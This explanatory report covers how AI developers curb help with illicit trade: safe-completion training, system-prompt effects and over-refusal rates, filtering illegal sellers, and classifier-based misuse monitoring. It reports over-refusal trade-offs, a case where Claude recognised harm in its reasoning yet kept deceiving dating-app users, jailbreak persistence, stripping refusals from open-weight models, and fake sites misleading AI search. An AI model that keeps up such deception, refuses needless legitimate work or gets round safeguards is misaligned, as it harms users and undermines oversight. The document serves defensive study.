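Under the yes-or-no rule, the developer has to label the request before seeing any reply. If the label is "refuse", the overview receives no reward, even though it would protect a shopper. If the label is "answer", the working plan receives as much reward as the overview, and more if detail earns extra. With safe completion, the overview receives the most reward whoever is asking, so the developer doesn't need to guess who that is.

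If the user adds that they want to sell fakes, the overview breaks the policy. Its safety score might fall to 0.2, which would reduce its reward to 0.16, and the refusal that gives a reason would then score highest.

One weakness of the formula is that it rates the working plan and the bare refusal almost equally, although the plan could get people hurt and the refusal is merely unhelpful. This matters little while the model can find a better reply than either. A more practical concern is that the formula can reward a small violation more than full compliance. A reply with a helpfulness score of 1.0 and a safety score of 0.9 would receive a reward of 0.90, more than the completely safe overview. Developers who use this reward therefore need a grader that gives very low safety scores to any detail they want to rule out.

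### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues trained and compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completion but also differed from o3 in its design, data and general ability. The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT use, more than half of them about illicit wrongdoing. Each model answered every request four times.

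In the controlled experiment, safe completion made replies to dual-use requests safer and left overall safety about the same on harmless and openly malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. GPT-5 was also a more capable model, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to safe completion.

In the controlled experiment, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the model trained to refuse on openly malicious requests in the illicit category. The researchers think the additional failures were probably less serious, but a developer who adopts the method should still test these requests separately, because an overall average could hide a decline.

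Safe completion also raised helpfulness scores on malicious requests by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1, safety information scores 2, and a partial answer or a suitable alternative scores 3, so a model could gain a point by adding a warning to its refusals, without helping the user do any harm.

The automated safety graders used OpenAI's own policies, but human reviewers who had not seen those policies agreed with the graders when they compared replies to 2,000 of the requests, all on illicit behaviour. In the controlled experiment, the reviewers judged 90 per cent of the safe-completion replies safe, against 87 per cent for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the other reply more helpful in 30 per cent. The share of replies they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for safe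 completion. Even so, they judged about one safe-completion reply in ten unsafe or borderline unsafe.

The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On 620 requests related to biological risks, 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's. With a similar change for drugs, more of the unsafe replies would reveal slightly too much rather than give a usable method, but the biology figures do not show whether that change occurred.

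Other researchers want to keep a firmer line between requests to refuse and requests to answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes earlier refusal training as often "shallow and brittle", but its proposed method keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and a constructive alternative by steering the model while it is running. This method and safe completion would probably produce similar replies to a request to forge a passport. They are more likely to differ on dual-use questions, where a model trained on safe completion has more freedom to give a partial answer.

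### What a system prompt adds

A system prompt lets a developer change a model's behaviour without retraining it. The model reads the prompt along with the conversation, so a new instruction takes effect at once. To keep following that instruction, the model must give it more weight than a user's request to ignore it. OpenAI trains its models to give system messages the highest priority, followed by messages from businesses that build on the models, and then users' messages.

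OpenAI found that, for a model that flattered its users, changing the system prompt affected replies less than further post-training did. The effect may depend on the behaviour, and Anthropic's figures show that the system prompt has a large effect on replies to harmful requests. The table shows over-refusal rates beside unsafe-answer rates, which are 100 minus the percentage of harmless replies in the Fable 5.1 system card.

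| Model | Unsafe answers, no system prompt | Unsafe answers, Claude app | Over-refusals, no system prompt | Over-refusals, Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

Without the app's prompt, Fable 5.1 had the highest unsafe-answer rate of the four models. With the prompt, its rate was almost the same as that of Fable 5, which had the lowest. Fable 5.1 depends more heavily on its instructions than Opus 5 does, since removing the prompt made its rate about eleven times as high, compared with about two and a half times for Opus 5.

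The app's prompt for Fable 5.1 has a paragraph on illegal drugs, probably because the model tends to add practical detail after refusing a drug question. Anthropic also found Opus 5's replies longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, but the prompt for Opus 5 has no such paragraph. Only a test with and without the paragraph could confirm this explanation.

### Customers who do not use Anthropic's prompt

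The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* calls the model's everyday safety a little worse on single requests but "basically fine". That is fair for people who use the app, but less reassuring for a business that uses Anthropic's API, where the system prompt is empty until the business writes one.

If such a business received 1,000 harmful requests like those in Anthropic's test, it could expect about 53 unsafe answers, compared with about 5 in the app. These numbers may be too high for a finished product, because Anthropic switched off its additional safeguards for the test. They also don't measure how many harmful requests a business receives, which could range from almost none for a homework helper to several every day for an online pharmacy's assistant.

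The business can copy Anthropic's published wording on drugs, but it can't assume that this paragraph alone will reproduce the app's results. It may also need different rules, since a pharmacy has to discuss doses of prescribed medicines and a gambling advice service has to discuss self-exclusion. The business should write its own instructions and test them on harmful and legitimate requests from its own field, using the exact system prompt it will deploy.

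In the child safety section of the system card, Anthropic similarly encourages these businesses to put safeguards in their system prompts. In simulated conversations on child safety, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 84 per cent of conversations without a system prompt and all of them with the app's system prompt.

Advice to put safety instructions in the system prompt only helps businesses that want to prevent misuse. Someone who pays for access to run a fraud can leave the system prompt empty or fill it with instructions to cooperate. The developer then has to rely on the model's training and on checks outside the model. Anyone comparing published safety scores should therefore check whether the models were tested with a system prompt.

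A business also needs to repeat its tests when it changes models, because a prompt written for the weaknesses of one version may not suit the next. Without a prompt, Fable 5.1 gave more unsafe answers than the older Fable 5. Anthropic has since released an upgrade, described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### The cost of caution

All four models in the table refused more legitimate requests with the app's prompt than without it. The increases were small, but they matter because legitimate requests probably far outnumber harmful ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects were harmful, then at Fable 5.1's test rates the prompt would prevent about 5 unsafe answers and cause about 34 unnecessary refusals.

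Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the answers contain. Inconveniencing seven customers is easy to justify if it withholds a synthesis route, but hard to justify if the unsafe answer was a slightly too detailed remark that discouraged drug use anyway. The refusals can also do harm, for instance if one of the seven was asking whether two drugs are dangerous together. A developer can put rough weights on these outcomes and choose the instructions with the lowest expected harm. The mix of requests in this example is invented, and rates on a test set may differ from those among real users.

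Anthropic's measure of over-refusal is also incomplete because it counts only replies in which the model declined to engage. It would miss a polite answer that omitted the fact a nurse needed. This gap matters more as developers move from refusals to safe completions, because caution then leads to vague answers rather than refusals. OpenAI's check for judgmental warnings comes closer to measuring this effect.

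Simply making a model more cautious usually reduces unsafe answers but increases over-refusals. To reduce both, developers have to make the model better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, or at writing replies that are safe for either kind of user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer requests unnecessarily.

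The claim is plausible because more capable models should understand context better, but OpenAI's choice of test cases makes it hard to tell how much the handling of harmful requests has improved. OpenAI built the test set around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. A new model will tend to look better on those known failures, even if it has new failures that the set does not contain. OpenAI also notes that some of the higher jailbreak-resistance scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A high safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the over-refusal rate.

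Without a system prompt, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 refused fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5 but gave more unsafe answers. The safety classifiers around a model involve a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed harmful requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on Fable 5 by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms.

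### Jailbreaks and open-weight models

Jailbreaks still sometimes succeed against trained models, and OpenAI calls them "an endemic issue for AI models". OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with a fixed set of jailbreaks about biology, violence and computer security, and the model withstood between 91.5 and 98.3 per cent of them, depending on the category. Half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise those. OpenAI ran the tests without its other safeguards, which would stop some of the jailbreaks that succeeded.

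Persistence helps an attacker. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a person who learns from each failure may do better. OpenAI accounts for persistence in another test, where an attacker can adjust its approach over several messages and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. A developer who expects determined users should give more weight to that kind of result than to the success rate for single attempts, and should limit how often one account can try again.

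Refusal training has a more basic limitation in open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Anyone with the weights and some technical skill can then train the refusals away, using the same techniques that taught the model to refuse. This takes far less work than building a model from scratch, because the model already contains the knowledge. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its own models, which have no safeguards, for testing.

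The person running a downloaded model chooses its system prompt and can leave out filters or monitoring. The original developer cannot suspend that person's account or recall the copy. Refusal training in an open-weight model still protects ordinary users who use it unchanged, including a teenager using an app built on it. It does little to stop someone willing to retrain the model, so a developer deciding whether to publish the weights should assess what the model can do with its refusals removed.

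## Keeping illegal sellers out of search answers and purchases

A model that follows its policy carefully can still recommend an illegal seller, because training cannot keep it up to date on who holds a licence. Tupikova reports that three of the ten assistants in October's Dutch tests listed unlicensed casinos as legal. Evans (2026) adds in *New study finds AI assistants wrongly label unlicensed casinos as KSA-approved* that assistants said the KSA, the Dutch gambling regulator, had approved such casinos.

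### Promotional pages from illegal sellers

Illegal operators also write much of the text about themselves that models draw on. Paulo Dimas, who heads the Center for Responsible AI in Portugal, told Peigné and Portocarrero that these operators publish billions of promotional pages online, and that models learn the operators' marketing language from this "poisoned training data". This is an expert's explanation rather than a measurement, but it fits the replies the journalists collected, some of which read like adverts.

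Retrieval brings in more text of this kind. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that 380 of 8,933 top-ranked results for realistic queries, or 4.3 per cent, came from content farms or similarly unreliable sites. Comparing answers with and without search showed that poor results could change a model's recommendations, often making it more accepting of risky or unproven treatments.

*Casino Sites Hijack Gambling Harm Experts' Identities* (2026) reports that a Guardian investigation found 28 websites using the names and photographs of British academics who study gambling harm to promote unlicensed casinos. A model that looks for expert endorsement would count these pages as trustworthy.

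Luo and colleagues showed that a fake website can easily pass as genuine. They built a website about an invented subject and, three weeks later, an imitation that claimed to be official and called the original unreliable. They asked the AI search engine Perplexity about the subject, using eight underlying models. With all eight, Perplexity presented the imitation as authentic and attached warnings to the real site. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows why a filter needs evidence that the seller did not write, such as an entry in a regulator's register.

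### Blocking listed domains

The simplest filter removes any site on a list of known illegal sellers. In Greece, ChatGPT recommended ten casinos that were all on the national regulator's public blacklist, so checking the answer against that list would have caught every one.

A blocklist contains only sites that somebody has already found, and an operator can replace a blocked domain with a new one. Cloned shops are a particular problem because a new clone won't be on any list. TechSpot reports that the copies of Russell & Bromley's site took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. ChatGPT also linked to clones of Dunelm, another British retailer. Criminals also add pages to legitimate websites, where blocking the whole domain would block an innocent business, so the list needs to include exact addresses as well as domains.

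Developers have to import new entries daily, follow redirects to the site that actually sells the goods, and give wrongly listed businesses a way to appeal. They also need to test their filtering for each kind of product. In Ashraf and colleagues' 2023 searches, Google's tool returned no illegal sellers of amoxicillin or omeprazole, and Bing's returned none for sildenafil, yet both returned illegal sellers of other medicines. The researchers thought this suggested that both companies already filtered some sellers, but inconsistently.

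An automated detector can catch domains that are not on any blocklist. Luo and colleagues trained one on 5,000 phishing addresses and 5,000 legitimate ones, using 16 features of the address, the domain and the page's code. An agent that combined this detector with a language model reviewing the answer's text dealt with around 83 per cent of high-risk replies. When the language model was only instructed to watch out for bad sites, 64 of 70 replies remained high-risk, which suggests that such instructions are a weak substitute for checking the sites.

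The detector's reported false-alarm rate of 34 per cent understates how often it flagged harmless links, because the researchers divided the number of false alarms by the number of all links rather than harmless ones. The detector also relies on features of phishing sites, and an unlicensed casino with an old domain and a well-built website may have none of them.

### Allowing only licensed sellers

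With an allowlist, the chatbot names a seller only if its domain is on a list of licensed sellers. This automatically excludes new domains and clones, provided the software compares exact domains. If it compares business names instead, a clone that uses a licensed seller's name will get through.

The main weakness is geography, since a single worldwide list would approve sellers in places where they cannot legally trade. National lists may also be too broad, because laws can differ between states. *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) found that all the leading chatbots gave direct links to markets for betting on the Texas Senate race. Betting on an election is a misdemeanour in Texas, and 32 US states prohibit it. Each entry therefore needs to specify where the seller may trade and what type of product it may sell, as well as its domain.

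The rules also change at short notice. In January 2026 Google banned all online gambling adverts aimed at Ethiopia, with immediate effect, and revoked existing certificates. In February it announced that it would accept gambling adverts in the United Arab Emirates from operators authorised by the national regulator, and it began doing so in March. A developer with an allowlist has to track such changes in every country where it names sellers. An allowlist also leaves out lawful sellers that haven't been added yet, which mostly hurts small and new businesses.

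### Checking a register when the user asks

A stored list of sellers is out of date as soon as a regulator suspends a licence. A chatbot can avoid this problem by looking up the seller while it prepares the answer, and Ashraf and colleagues' method could serve as a template. They used two databases, one from LegitScript, a company that monitors online pharmacies, and one from the US National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), which lists sites it does not recommend. They also looked for an official verification logo and tested whether it linked to the national authority's website, since anyone can copy the image. If a link redirected the user, they judged the final site.

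The two researchers who classified the sites agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.98 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is the maximum), so their criteria may be clear enough to turn into software. A pharmacy counted as legitimate if either database approved it and as illegal if it had a bad rating, which leaves it unclear how to classify a pharmacy with both. A cautious system would treat that pharmacy as unverified and not name it.

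Live checks work only if software can read the regulator's register and someone repairs the connection when the regulator redesigns its website. If a lookup fails, the chatbot should refer the user to the register and not name any sellers. A valid entry proves only that the seller has a licence, so the check would miss a licensed pharmacy that had started selling prescription medicines without prescriptions.

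### Ranking and warnings

Developers can also rank trustworthy sellers higher without removing the others. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists availability, price, quality and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller among its ranking factors. The list does not include licence status, and OpenAI does not verify reviews or ratings. Favouring the primary seller should help against clones of well-known shops, but it requires knowing who the primary seller is. In the Podqi tests, risky sites most often displaced smaller brands, according to Landymore, and questions about a brand's regional website seemed especially likely to bring up risky sites. Ranking also cannot keep an illegal seller out of first place if every page found belongs to one.

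When a chatbot names illegal sellers but adds a warning, it leaves the choice to the user. ChatGPT told British users to do their own safety checks while listing casinos outside the Gamstop self-exclusion scheme. In France, Copilot named ten casinos that don't check identity, while saying that it did not encourage their use. Even with these warnings, a person with a gambling problem gets the casino names they asked for.

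Warnings can also make a filter look more effective than it is. Luo and colleagues' defence kept the original answer and added cautions and safer alternatives. They counted a reply as improved if it identified the risk, so some of the improved replies may still have contained the harmful link. A filter should remove the link if a register shows that the seller is illegal. Warnings are more suitable when the seller's status is uncertain or the law differs between neighbouring jurisdictions.

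### What advertisers and merchants must prove

Advertising systems are stricter than search because sellers must apply and the company can demand documents. From August 2026, Google requires gambling advertisers to show a valid local licence for every region they target, with a separate application for each country. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Gambling Certification Applications & Standards Update On 8/26* (2026) quotes the rules in full. Operators must display their licence number, and comparison sites may link only to operators licensed in the region. Google's *Update to Gambling and Games Policy* (2026) bars certification of sites on free hosting platforms and domains the advertiser doesn't own. Advertisers must also tell Google immediately if a licence expires or a regulator suspends it.

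Google's *Prescription drug services* permits pharmacy adverts in 31 countries and territories, and only from certified advertisers. Some certificates first require accreditation from an outside body such as LegitScript or NABP. In 23 of those places, approved advertisers may bid on prescription drug names.

These systems have exceptions. PPC Land's *Google drops certification for gambling ads in 37 markets on Authorized Buyers* reports that, in many countries, companies that buy advertising space through this Google service can run gambling adverts without a certificate if they arrange them through direct deals instead of open auctions.

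OpenAI excludes whole categories of adverts and products, so it mostly avoids having to judge licences. OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated in November 2026, ban gambling adverts and limit health adverts to approved US advertisers in listed categories, which do not include pharmacies. Reviewers and automated systems check both the advert and the page it leads to. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* apply to merchants and product listings in its shopping features, and prohibit gambling, prescription-only medicines, counterfeits, false documents and wildlife contraband. Merchants may not impersonate another brand, and OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service* make them responsible for the product information they submit.

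None of this necessarily covers a casino or pharmacy that a chatbot finds on the open web and mentions in an ordinary answer. Ashraf and colleagues complained of the same gap in search engines, which screened adverts effectively but seemed to leave unpaid results uncontrolled. An illegal seller that could not buy an advert may therefore get a free recommendation. A company that runs both a search engine and a chatbot could use its list of certified advertisers as part of an allowlist, though that list would omit lawful pharmacies that never advertise.

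### Merchant checks and confirmation before an agent buys

According to Google, its new checkout in AI Mode and Gemini is open only to selected merchants, for eligible products in the United States, Canada and Australia, and the merchant remains the legal seller. Google's *Prepare your Merchant Center account* explains that each product is ineligible unless the merchant switches it on, and that merchants must supply any legally required warnings. Age-restricted and prohibited products are not eligible, according to *Google’s Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP)*, a guide from DataFeedWatch, a company that manages product listings.

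Other services can buy from more sellers. Google also has an agent that buys directly on a merchant's own website. Ortutay and Sweet (2026) report in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* that OpenAI's Instant Checkout worked with a limited set of merchants until OpenAI retired it in March 2026, whereas the Visa service that followed in June could work at any merchant that takes Visa. Checks at payment matter more as the pool of possible sellers grows, because checks at enrolment then protect less.

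Most of these products ask the buyer to confirm the order. The e-commerce company Shopify lets browser agents place an order once the buyer has approved it, according to *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026). Confirmation lets buyers catch mistaken orders, but they can spot an illegal seller only if the screen shows details such as the seller's registered name, exact web address and licence status. The software should fetch those details from the register again when it asks for confirmation, in case the agent has followed a redirect since the search.

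The rules for disputes have the same gap. Visa considers whether the customer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. A deposit at an unlicensed casino by someone on a self-exclusion register could meet both conditions.

Users may also confirm fewer purchases over time. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, expects people to approve most purchases at first, but imagines an agent asking, after a thousand approvals, whether it can stop checking. Developers could let users waive approval for groceries but still require it for any category that needs a licence. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* prohibits illegal use and use for regulated activities without following the law, but this rule governs the user's conduct and does not help a user who has mistaken a rogue pharmacy for a real one.

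### Language models that detect illicit listings

Marketplaces and police can also use language models to find illegal offers. Tran, Nguyen and Wilson tested this in *Detection of Illicit Content on Online Marketplaces using Large Language Models* (2026), using 4,178 pages from the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software. The pages came from a multilingual collection, about 85 per cent of it in English. Each page was labelled as illicit or not and placed in one of 40 categories, such as illegal drugs or counterfeit credit cards.

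The researchers used about 80 per cent of the pages for training, 10 per cent for tuning and 10 per cent (418 pages) for testing. They adapted two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3, by training a small set of added parameters. For comparison, they trained a support vector machine (SVM), an older method that needs much less computing power, using weighted word counts.

The table gives accuracy and the macro F1 score. F1 combines precision (P), the share of pages flagged for a category that belong in it, with recall (R), the share of the category's pages that the model flags: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The macro score averages F1 across categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

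| Model | Illicit or not: accuracy | Illicit or not: macro F1 | 40 categories: accuracy | 40 categories: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

The SVM did about as well as Llama on the simple question, where their scores differed by 0.01, or about four pages. Llama was clearly better at sorting pages into categories, especially rare ones. Part of that lead may be because training gave rare categories extra weight for the language models but apparently not for the SVM. The scores for rare categories also rest on very few examples, since the 418 test pages were spread over 40 categories. A marketplace could reasonably screen every page with the SVM, which costs less to run, and send flagged pages to a language model for sorting.

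Tran and colleagues did not test sellers who disguise their wording, and they expect accuracy to fall as the language of illegal trade changes. A bigger obstacle for chatbots is that dark-web pages often state openly what they sell, while an unlicensed pharmacy on the ordinary web copies the language of a licensed one. A text detector can therefore help find drug dealers and forgers, but it cannot replace the register of licensed pharmacies.

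### One pharmacy query from retrieval to answer

Suppose someone in Germany has a prescription for amoxicillin and asks a chatbot where to order it online. The software first determines the country, then searches. The table shows seven invented results and how a combination of these controls would handle each one.

| Page found | What the system does |
|---|---|
| A pharmacy on a list of rogue sites | Removes it with the blocklist |
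| A week-old pharmacy site that is on no list | Removes it, because the allowlist has no entry for it |
| A copy of a licensed pharmacy at a similar address | Removes it, because the address doesn't match exactly |
| A pharmacy licensed only in Canada | Removes it, because the licence doesn't cover Germany |
| A German pharmacy that lost its licence yesterday | Removes it after the live check |
| A "best online pharmacies" article | Ignores its recommendations, because anyone could have written them |
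| A German pharmacy with a current licence | Keeps it |

The software should remove illegal sellers from the search results before the model reads the pages. Otherwise the model might repeat a rogue pharmacy's claims even after the software has deleted the link. A second check has to cover every name and link in the finished reply, because the model can recall a seller from training and a separate component may add its own links. Such links appeared beneath Bing's refusal to help buy fentanyl.

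The final answer names the remaining pharmacy, tells the user that the pharmacy will ask for the prescription, and links to its entry in the official register. It doesn't need a general warning about online pharmacies, because the pharmacy it names has passed the checks. If no pharmacy had passed, the answer would have linked to the register and suggested a local pharmacy.

The user might then paste in the cloned site's address and ask whether that site is cheaper. Luo and colleagues found that such questions are risky. When they gave ChatGPT Search 53 harmful addresses that it had previously only listed as sources, 34 appeared in the answer itself. The system should run the same checks on a pasted address and tell the user that it does not match the licensed pharmacy's. OpenAI's shopping rules exclude prescription medicines, so a user who asks the chatbot to place the order would have to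 complete the purchase on the pharmacy's own website.

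## Monitoring conversations and accounts for misuse

Developers examine conversations and the history of each account to find users who are forging passports or running romance scams. A licence register can expose an unlicensed pharmacy, but it can't reveal this kind of misuse. There is too much material for people to read it all, so safety classifiers do most of the screening.

### How a safety classifier works

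Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company built one set of classifiers. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules for what the classifier should flag and what it should let through. They turn the rules into training examples, train a small AI model on them and test whether it flags the right conversations. If the classifier detects a restricted biology task or a harmful reply, the software sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology than Fable 5, so the user still gets an answer but one that is less useful for building a weapon.

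It is hard to decide which requests the classifier should catch. Anthropic deliberately sets it to catch some that are very likely harmless, and calls this a safety margin. When Fable 5 launched, the margin was so wide that almost every biology question went to a weaker model. Anthropic narrowed it in August by describing harmless uses in more detail in the rules, asking experts to comment and retraining the classifier. Far more questions about symptoms and lab results now reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

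Anthropic accepted the early false alarms because the misuse it feared could be catastrophic. That reasoning is harder to apply to medicines. Failing to catch one question about sedatives does far less damage than failing to catch one step towards a pandemic, and patients and carers routinely ask about sedatives. Such a wide safety margin would mostly affect people with a good reason to ask.

Checking a request can stop the model before it writes anything. But a harmless-looking request can still produce a harmful reply, so developers check replies too. For higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also has "activation classifiers", which look for patterns in the model's internal calculations as it writes. If a pattern suggests that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check examines it, then blocks the reply or lets it continue. The patterns differ between models,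 so OpenAI has to retrain the classifiers for each one.

### Whether classifiers cover drugs and fraud

Anthropic can run several classifiers on a conversation at once, each detecting a specific kind of harm, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The report's overview does not list the harms, but elsewhere the company names biology, cybersecurity, and high-yield explosives and weapons. OpenAI describes its main monitoring system for two areas, cybersecurity and biology/chemistry. Neither company describes a comparable system for illegal drugs or fraud. Both ban accounts for fraud, so they must have some way of finding it, but outsiders can't tell how much of it they catch.

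OpenAI offers businesses a free moderation model with a category called "illicit", which covers content that gives advice or instructions on wrongdoing, such as how to shoplift. In its guide, OpenAI suggests using the results to filter content, send it for review or act against an account. The model accepts text and images but not audio, so a business with a voice assistant would need to check transcripts.

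A single broad label puts a shoplifting tip and instructions for making a drug in the same category, so a business that wanted to treat them differently would have to add its own rules. A reply that recommends a rogue pharmacy without giving any instructions might not receive the label.

### A quick check, then a thorough one

OpenAI monitors Astra in two stages. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation touches on one of the covered subjects. If it does, a slower reasoning model identifies which threat on OpenAI's list the reply matches, if any, and blocks the reply if the risk is high.

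It is hard to infer a user's intentions from the topic of a conversation alone. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT up to three times more often to identify scams than to run them. A quick check for conversations about scams could therefore flag more potential victims than criminals, so a flag should lead only to a closer review.

Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose 1 in 10,000 chatbot conversations is harmful, or 1,000 out of 10 million. A quick check flags 95 per cent of the harmful conversations (its recall) and 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). A thorough check is then run only on the flagged conversations, with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. All these numbers are invented.

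| Stage | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the quick check | 950 | about 50,000 | 1.9% |
| After the thorough check | 855 | about 1,000 | 46% |

The last column comes from a formula in which p is the share of conversations that are harmful, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate:

share of flags that are right = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

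For the two checks together, R is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and F is 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001. The thorough check removes 98 per cent of the false alarms but misses 95 more cases. More than half of the remaining flags are still wrong. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful instead of 1 in 10,000, about 90 per cent of the final flags would be right with the same checks.

Using the quick check first also saves money. If the thorough check cost 100 times as much, running it on every conversation would cost as much as a billion quick checks, while running it only on the roughly 51,000 flagged conversations would cost about as much as 5 million.

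Multiplying the rates assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, which is probably too optimistic. Both may flag a nurse's conversation about opioid doses for the same reasons. If the thorough check wrongly confirmed 20 per cent of the quick check's false alarms instead of 2 per cent, about 10,000 harmless conversations would still be flagged, and only 8 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. Developers should therefore test the thorough check on conversations the quick check has already flagged, since its score on ordinary traffic would be misleading.

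The classifiers also add more protection if their failures are independent of failures in the model's own trained refusals. Suppose the model wrongly answers 5 per cent of harmful requests and the classifiers miss 14.5 per cent. If the failures are independent, about 0.7 per cent of harmful requests get through both. If the same jailbreak tends to defeat both, the figure could be as high as 5 per cent. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from the classifiers to "decorrelate" the two, which should reduce shared failures but can't rule them out.

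### What can follow a flag

Flagging a conversation or account can lead to anything from a slightly worse answer for the user to a visit from the police. The response should be milder when the flag is less likely to be correct.

| Response | Cost to someone flagged by mistake | Evidence it should need |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a less capable model | A weaker answer | One automated flag |
| Blocked reply | No answer, perhaps to an urgent question | A flag that the thorough check has confirmed |
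| Warning | Worry, and perhaps reluctance to ask again | A clear breach of the policy |
| Human review | A stranger reads a private conversation | A serious or repeated flag |
| Suspension | Loss of the account and the work in it | A pattern that a person has confirmed |
| Referral to police | A possible criminal investigation | A specific, serious threat that a person has confirmed |

Switching to a weaker model works well for biology because that model has less knowledge of the subject. It would be less effective against forged documents or scam messages, which don't require much expertise. Blocking replies is more suitable for those, though the software should let emergency information through when it blocks the rest of a reply about drugs.

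In the invented example, suspending every account with a confirmed flag would punish more innocent users than guilty ones. Human reviewers could separate the two groups, but at ten minutes per flag, one reviewer would need about eight weeks to check the 1,855 flags left after both checks. Reviewing everything the quick check flagged would take more than four years. The example covers only 10 million conversations. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users held just one conversation a week, the same rates would require over 900 full-time reviewers.

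Developers can also make the model more cautious with particular users. OpenAI applies a more conservative refusal boundary in GPT-6 Astra to users flagged as high risk. In cybersecurity, this stricter setting rules out most of the dual-use help that Astra normally gives. In biology, Astra scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe completion with the stricter setting on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company monitors high-risk users across more context to catch cyber abuse.

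OpenAI has not described such a setting for drugs or fraud, but it would suit both. A user who had repeatedly asked for forged documents could lose help with realistic ID designs but still get help with a CV. A mistaken flag can reinforce itself, because the user gets more refusals, rewords the questions to get an answer, and may then appear to be trying to get round the safeguards. Reviewers should therefore discount rewording that began only after the stricter setting took effect.

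### Signals from the whole account

Some misuse doesn't show in any single message. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play many of the people on them, but advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 invented personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The system prompt looked like one for an ordinary role-play or companion product, and nothing within a conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few sampled cases, Claude mentioned the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character in its reply.

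A classifier that judged each exchange separately would have found little. The scheme is much easier to see across accounts, because the personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

Illicit trade can be just as hard to spot. Anthropic also banned a procurement manager in Russia who used Claude to source goods through intermediaries in other countries, probably for government and defence customers. The manager described the work to a superior as a way round European trade controls, but each supplier search and request for quotes looked mundane on its own.

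OpenAI reviews an account more closely if it crosses a risk threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and in some cases a person then examines it. The company looks for repeated attempts and escalation towards harm. Another of its safeguards, called "safety context", combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI tested it on self-harm and violence. For drugs, a similar system might flag an account that moved over several weeks from asking about a substance's effects to asking about producing and selling it.

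A simple count of flags can mislead because false alarms cluster in certain accounts. If they fell at random, at the example's rate of 1 in 10,000, an account with 100 conversations would have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of collecting two or more. But a pharmacist asks about controlled drugs every working day, and a bank's fraud investigator regularly pastes in scam messages. An automatic ban after a fixed number of flags would remove these people. Links to accounts the developer has already banned are better evidence of misuse, as is a change in what the user asks for.

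An account may also be used by people other than its owner. Anthropic found a reseller passing on messages from more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account. In another case, an attacker used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks, so the activity would have appeared under the victim's name. Like Anthropic, OpenAI accepts identifiers for the individual users of a business's app, so it can act against one user without cutting off the whole app.

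### What the threat reports disclose

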